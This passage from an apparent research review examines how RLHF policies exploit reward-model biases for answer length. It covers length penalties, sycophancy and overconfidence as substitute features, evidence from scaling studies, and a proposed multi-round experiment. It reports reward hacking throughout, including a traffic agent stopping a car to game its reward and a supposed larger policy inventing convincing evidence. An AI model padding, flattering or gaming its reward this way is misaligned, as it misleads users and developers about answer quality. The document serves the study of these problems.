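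Training without a penalty also added only 12 tokens to the average answer, perhaps partly because of the 256-token limit, so there was very little length growth to correct. The middle setting brought answers back to about their original length, with small and uncertain effects on accuracy and confidence. Clear harm appeared only when the penalty made answers much shorter than they had been before training. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against severe penalties than against undoing length exploitation.

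The intervals at the highest setting are also wide, because there were only four runs and their results varied. TriviaQA is a narrow measure of quality. The policies were trained on general requests, but the reported results do not cover how well they answered such requests, so the shorter answers may have been better or worse for ordinary users.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, is another feature that might replace length. Among 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement. In the training experiment, however, the policies did not become significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

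### Thirty papers and a proposed test

*Reward Bias Substitution* also reviews 30 published studies of corrections for reward-model biases and concludes that none reports enough evidence to show that its correction worked. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of these the drop appeared only when the researchers retested the method. Another 12 measured the trained policy's answers and reported an improvement, but did not check a stated set of other features for side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's answers improved.

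Even so, the twelve studies with better policies may well have achieved what they claimed, and a side effect can be too small to matter. But none of the 30 studies in the review measured whether the trained policy had become more confident. Win rates like those from Bu and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues also leave this question open, because a judge may like a confident answer without checking that it is right.

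The proposed remedy is to test each correction on the answers it leads to. Developers would briefly optimise a policy against the corrected reward model, or use that model to select the best of several samples, which needs no further training. They would repeat this with at least two starting models, because the same correction can help one and harm another. Besides correctness, they would report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, and how much the correction changed the spread of the reward scores.

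If quality falls, the paper recommends trying weaker versions of the correction, such as subtracting a quarter, half or three quarters of the length term. If one improves on the uncorrected reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length was probably carrying information about quality, and no single penalty will fix the problem, though a correction that depends on the question might still help.

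These tests can find side effects only in the features the developer measures, so the paper advises claiming no more than "no substitution within the measured panel." The tests also need a measure of true quality. Factual questions have known answers, but for open-ended requests the developer has to rely on raters or another model, which may share the reward model's biases.

### Repairing the reward in every round

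The paper argues that when developers correct one bias per round, each correction may create the bias that the next round has to remove. For example, a length penalty in one round might lead to overconfident answers, and a confidence penalty in the next might lead to excessive agreement. This is plausible, but the experiments do not test it, because the reward model stayed fixed in the training runs and nobody collected new labels on the overconfident answers.

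New labels could stop the process if raters noticed that the shorter answers were confidently wrong. If raters could not check the facts and preferred a confident tone, retraining would reinforce the bias toward confidence, as it can with length.

Applying several linear projections to one fixed reward model has the same result as removing all the features at once, so repeated correction is not harmful in itself. This no longer holds if developers retrain the reward model between corrections, re-estimate each correction on the new scores, or combine different types of correction. Real training rounds usually involve at least one of these, so earlier corrections can affect later rounds in ways that a single-round experiment would miss.

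To test the argument, researchers could run several rounds of labelling and retraining with and without a length correction, and measure the same features of the policy's answers after each round. If confidence or sycophancy rose further in every corrected round but not in the uncorrected ones, that would be evidence that the side effects of repeated corrections compound. If it rose once and then fell as new labels arrived, retraining would have removed the correction's side effect.

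## What small studies can predict about production training

Most measurements of length exploitation come from training runs much smaller than those behind commercial assistants. Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, for example, had about 170 times as many parameters as the policy in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Companies may also train each policy for more steps, run more rounds and employ different raters.

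Researchers have varied most of these factors one at a time, but they seldom reported answer length. Much of the evidence is therefore about overoptimisation in general, and its implications for length are partly inferred.

### Larger policies

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. It did not exploit the reward model sooner, since the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward was also nearly the same.

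Gao and colleagues acknowledged that two policy sizes are too few to rule out a trend. Wolf and colleagues still cite their result as one reason for using such a small policy, so how well Wolf's four simulated rounds apply to larger models depends partly on whether that result holds.

Later work confirms that larger policies gain less. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies with 9 to 200 billion parameters against a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4 to 1.9 per cent as the policy grew. But we can't tell from a smaller gain how much of it is exploitation.

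Mahmoud and colleagues looked at exploitation more directly by repeating their medical experiment with policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the weaker verifier. All three policies reached similar verifier scores, and the panel of stronger models scored the larger policies higher. But among the criteria that the verifier newly counted as met, the share that the panel judged unmet grew at a similar rate for every size, so exploitation in this setting was not limited to small policies.

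Larger policies may even deteriorate sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters trained against language-model judges. When the judges reasoned before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest quality, as rated by a separate reference model, but declined after about 130 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked only near the end of the run. A study that used only the small policies and stopped at step 300 would probably have missed the decline. The experiments do not identify the cause of the decline. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning, larger policies did better.

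*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite for models that handle images as well as text, with reward hacking becoming less common as the models grew. The rate was still 11.9 per cent at 32 billion parameters with an improved reward and clean data. Because results differ this much between settings, policy size alone is a poor predictor of exploitation.

In an earlier study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and similar methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They calculated how much more probable training had made each new answer, then tested how well the answer's length predicted this change. Length was a much better predictor for the smallest model than for the other two.

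This suggests that studies of small policies overstate the role of length. But in DPO the policy itself learns from the labels, as a reward model would, so the improvement may come more from having a larger reward model than from having a larger policy.

### Larger reward models

Gao and colleagues varied the size of the reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, keeping the policy at 1.2 billion and the data at 90,000 comparisons. In their formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d (α − β log d), α hardly changed as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. The gold reward therefore peaked later and higher with larger reward models.

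Although the trend is smooth, extrapolations from it are sensitive to small errors in β. The gold reward peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so the value of d at the peak depends exponentially on α/β. The table shows the effect with an invented α of 1.

| β | KL distance at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak | Gold reward at 32 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 5.1 | 1.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 0.76 |
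| 0.45 | 11.5 | 1.53 | 1.25 |
| 0.40 | 20.1 | 1.79 | 1.74 |

A developer who estimated β at 0.50, give or take 10 per cent, could place the peak anywhere between 5 and 12 nats. Gao and colleagues also left out two even smaller reward models because they performed close to chance and did not fit the trend.

The best evidence on length specifically comes from a more recent paper, *WorldPM*, in which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using users' votes as labels. Being the longer answer correlated more strongly with the reward models' choices than with the users' votes. The difference shrank as the models and the dataset grew, but it did not disappear.

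Small set-ups may look worse because a reward model that has seen little data has learned the common pattern, that longer answers win, but not yet the exceptions. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' reward model agreed with voters on 82 per cent of the pairs where the longer answer had won, but on only 57 per cent of those where the shorter one had. Zhao and colleagues' uncorrected reward model had almost the same imbalance. With more data, agreement in Wang and colleagues' model stayed roughly constant on pairs where the longer answer had won, and rose slowly on the others, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

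The effect also appears in trained policies. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with the same recipe, varying the reward model from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The policy trained with the smallest reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers. Answer length was much more stable with the largest reward model, which also produced the highest style-corrected score on the Arena-Hard benchmark. This is the most direct evidence that a small experiment can exaggerate length growth within a single training run.

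However, a better reward model corrects only reward-model error, so the part of a small study's result that comes from rater bias could persist at any scale.

Larger reward models also don't help everywhere. Hou and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter reward model led to better reasoning than a 9-billion one, but the smaller model gave clearly better results on AlignBench, a test of general chat. They suggest that the larger one may have fitted noise in the preference labels. If so, it could also reproduce a bias towards length more closely, though they did not test this.

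### More preference data

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Making four passes through the same comparisons did not change the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Larger reward models needed about as much data as small ones to pass the threshold, although this result contradicted other findings within OpenAI and may be peculiar to the experiment.

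In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the first reward model trained on 1,000 pairs, well below the 2,000-pair threshold, while the version trained on all labels so far had 4,000 by the fourth round. Part of the improvement over rounds may therefore come from going from too little data to barely enough, which a company with a million labels would never see. More data cannot explain all of the improvement, because policies also avoided the first round's collapse when each reward model used only the newest 1,000 labels.

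Beyond the threshold, the benefit of more data depends on the dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) examined four preference datasets with 30,000 to 200,000 examples. For most of the datasets, more data did not improve accuracy on most tasks. The paper suggests that a dataset's content may matter more than its size. These findings can be reconciled with Wang and colleagues' results if progress comes mainly on the minority of pairs where the shorter answer won, since overall accuracy would then change little while the reliance on length fell.

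More data can also make results worse at the policy stage. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10 per cent to 20 or 50 per cent. Developers therefore can't assume that a result from a small dataset will improve steadily as they collect more data.

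### Longer optimisation

Extrapolating to larger KL distances has worked when everything else stayed the same. Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. They chose a formula using values of n up to 1,000, a KL distance of about 6 nats, and it accurately predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This is stronger evidence than a fit to existing data, but it covers less than a doubling of KL distance for one fixed policy.

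Production runs can be much longer than those in small studies. Singhal and colleagues' policies trained on roughly 10,000 to 13,000 answers, while Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 prompts. In these longer runs, the reward rose steadily, but performance on most reasoning tasks improved quickly and then levelled off. The policy has more opportunity to exploit the reward late in such a run, because it is still gaining reward with little measurable benefit.

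Length may nevertheless account for a smaller share of the policy's changes in a longer run. Rafailov and colleagues found that answer length best predicted those changes when a tight limit on KL distance kept them small. Researchers who rely on a short run could therefore overestimate length's share of the change and underestimate how much longer answers eventually become. Overoptimisation also persisted when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, so other features must have contributed.

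A difference in answer length between an old study and a new one may be due to the training algorithm rather than scale. Singhal and colleagues used PPO, while many recent experiments use GRPO. Hou and colleagues obtained similar benchmark scores with both, but GRPO lengthened answers considerably more and moved the policy further from the SFT model.

### When behaviour changes abruptly

Extrapolating any of these trends means assuming that a larger system differs from a smaller one only in degree. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this assumption on tasks that don't involve language. They trained agents to control simulated traffic, respond to an epidemic, manage blood glucose and play an Atari game, using nine flawed versions of the intended reward. They mainly varied the size of the agents' neural networks, by two to four orders of magnitude.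 The intended reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was a short average commute, but the agent's reward was the average speed of the cars. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the highway while slowing the others only slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged, which nothing in the small networks' results would have predicted. This kept the highway traffic moving and raised the average speed, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped car never got anywhere.

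The flawed reward and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the environments, even where the agents exploited the difference between them. Agents can therefore exploit a flawed reward even when it agrees with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

These were small networks with handwritten rewards, so the results show that abrupt shifts are possible but not that they are likely in RLHF. Length seems unlikely to shift abruptly, because a policy can add one sentence at a time and gain a little reward for each. A larger policy might switch from padding to an exploit that a smaller one cannot manage, such as inventing convincing evidence. Researchers who tracked only length could then record an apparent improvement just as the answers became worse.

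### Raters who see adapted answers

The people who label the data also differ between projects. Wang and colleagues compared three sets of labels: votes from Chatbot Arena, judgements by GPT-4, and judgements by trained annotators who followed written guidelines. They tested how much adding length and formatting to the reward model's score improved predictions of each set. Predictions improved a lot for the votes and GPT-4's judgements, but hardly at all for the trained annotators' judgements. This may be because the annotators were more careful, although the three sets also contain different answers. A length preference measured on public votes may therefore be an overestimate for a company that trains its raters, but about right for one that learns from its users' votes.

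A laboratory study usually has raters judge a fixed set of answers once, while raters in the fourth round of a production project judge answers from a policy that three earlier sets of labels have shaped. Even with identical raters, the study measures only how much they favor extra length at the starting policy's usual length. The result of repeated training depends on how much they favor it at the lengths later policies produce, in answers that do not exist when the study is run.

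In the length model, the same initial slope led to average response lengths from 274 to 420 tokens after four rounds, depending on how the raters' preference changed. Even a very precise measurement of the initial slope would not distinguish these cases.

Researchers could show their raters answers of many different lengths and estimate the slope at each. This would help, but training also selects the kind of padding that raters like. Suppose a language model lengthens the test answers equally by repetition, which lowers the score by 0.005 points per token, and by plausible but useless detail, which raises it by 0.01. The average slope is 0.0025, so an answer with 80 extra tokens wins 55 per cent of the time. A policy trained on these labels would learn to add detail and avoid repetition. In the next round, the slope on its answers would be 0.01, and 80 extra tokens would win 69 per cent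 of the time, even with the raters' preferences unchanged. The one-off test would therefore understate the slope fourfold.

Experience could also lead raters to score padded responses lower. A rater who has read the same cheerful introduction hundreds of times may start to mark it down, and developers who notice padding can tell raters to penalise it. Participants in a one-hour study have neither that experience nor the revised instructions.

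Wolf and colleagues compare repeated rounds of reward-model training with strategic classification, in which people change their behaviour to suit the rule that classifies them, as loan applicants might if they knew what the bank checked. Their simulation includes a policy that adapts in this way, but no rater who does.

The simulations also stopped after four or five rounds, when gains had become small, whereas Meta's social chat model went through 15 versions while its users' conversations changed. Gains that shrink by the fourth round under fixed conditions may not stay small when the prompts, the raters and their instructions keep changing.

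### Which way the error runs

Small studies probably understate exploitation. Most cover a single round of reward-model training, and many stop early or limit answers to a few hundred tokens. A more capable policy may also write padding that is harder to recognise.

Small studies may overstate how much production training exploits length, because they use weak reward models and small datasets, both of which encourage reliance on length. Researchers who want to study exploitation also let it happen, whereas a company that monitors answer length can stop a run early, add a penalty or release an earlier version of the policy. Those measures limit answer length, but they may also hide the fact that the reward model still favours padding.

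For a single run, the second argument has better support, mainly from *Nemotron-Cascade*. Older results from 7-billion-parameter reward models probably exaggerate how much reward-model error would lengthen answers in a current production run. For many rounds, the evidence does not favour either side, because the outcome depends on how raters respond to adapted answers, whatever the reward model's size.

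There is also no single small-scale figure to extrapolate from. With policies of the same size and the same training method, the share of the reward gain that came with longer answers ranged from 47 per cent on Stack to 98 per cent on WebGPT. Because the choice of dataset can move the figure by 51 points, one would have to rule it out as the cause before attributing a difference between two studies to scale.

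### A study that would narrow the gap

A useful experiment would run four rounds with new human labels in each, at two policy sizes. At each size, one series of policies would restart from the SFT model every round and use it as the KL reference. The other would continue from the previous round's policy and use that as the reference. Both series would share the first round, which has no earlier policy to continue from.

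The researchers would re-estimate the raters' slope for length on every policy's answers. Editors could cut padding from some of the answers, and raters could then choose between the original and the shorter version. This avoids the problem with artificially lengthened answers, because the policy itself would have written the padding. With about 700 pairs per policy, the study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 69 to 62 per cent in how often raters chose the longer version, at the 5 per cent significance level.

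Raters would also judge the same 700 pairs of old answers in every round. A change in their choices on these anchor pairs would mean that the raters had changed. If those choices stayed the same while the slope on new answers changed, the change would come from the answers. The number of labels is manageable.

| Purpose | Sets of comparisons | Comparisons per set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the reward models | 12 | 5,000 | 60,000 |
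| Estimating the slope for each policy | 16 | 700 | 11,200 |
| Anchor pairs | 5 | 700 | 3,500 |
| All | | | 74,700 |

Meta collected more comparisons than this in each of its last eight batches for Llama 2. Academic groups might struggle to pay for them, but a company that already employs raters could run the study alongside its normal work.

The token limit should be far above the expected answer length, so that it does not hide growth. The researchers should also run a control that trains for the same total number of steps against the first reward model, without new labels. If answers grew just as long in the control, the extra optimisation would be enough to explain the growth. Repeating each series with several random seeds would need more labels, but without this, a difference between two series could be due to chance.

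Results from two policy sizes can show a difference but not a reliable trend. The researchers could therefore use them to predict the answer length and the raters' slope for a third, larger policy, and publish the prediction before training that policy. A correct prediction would be better grounds for extrapolating to production than a close fit to the two sizes already measured.
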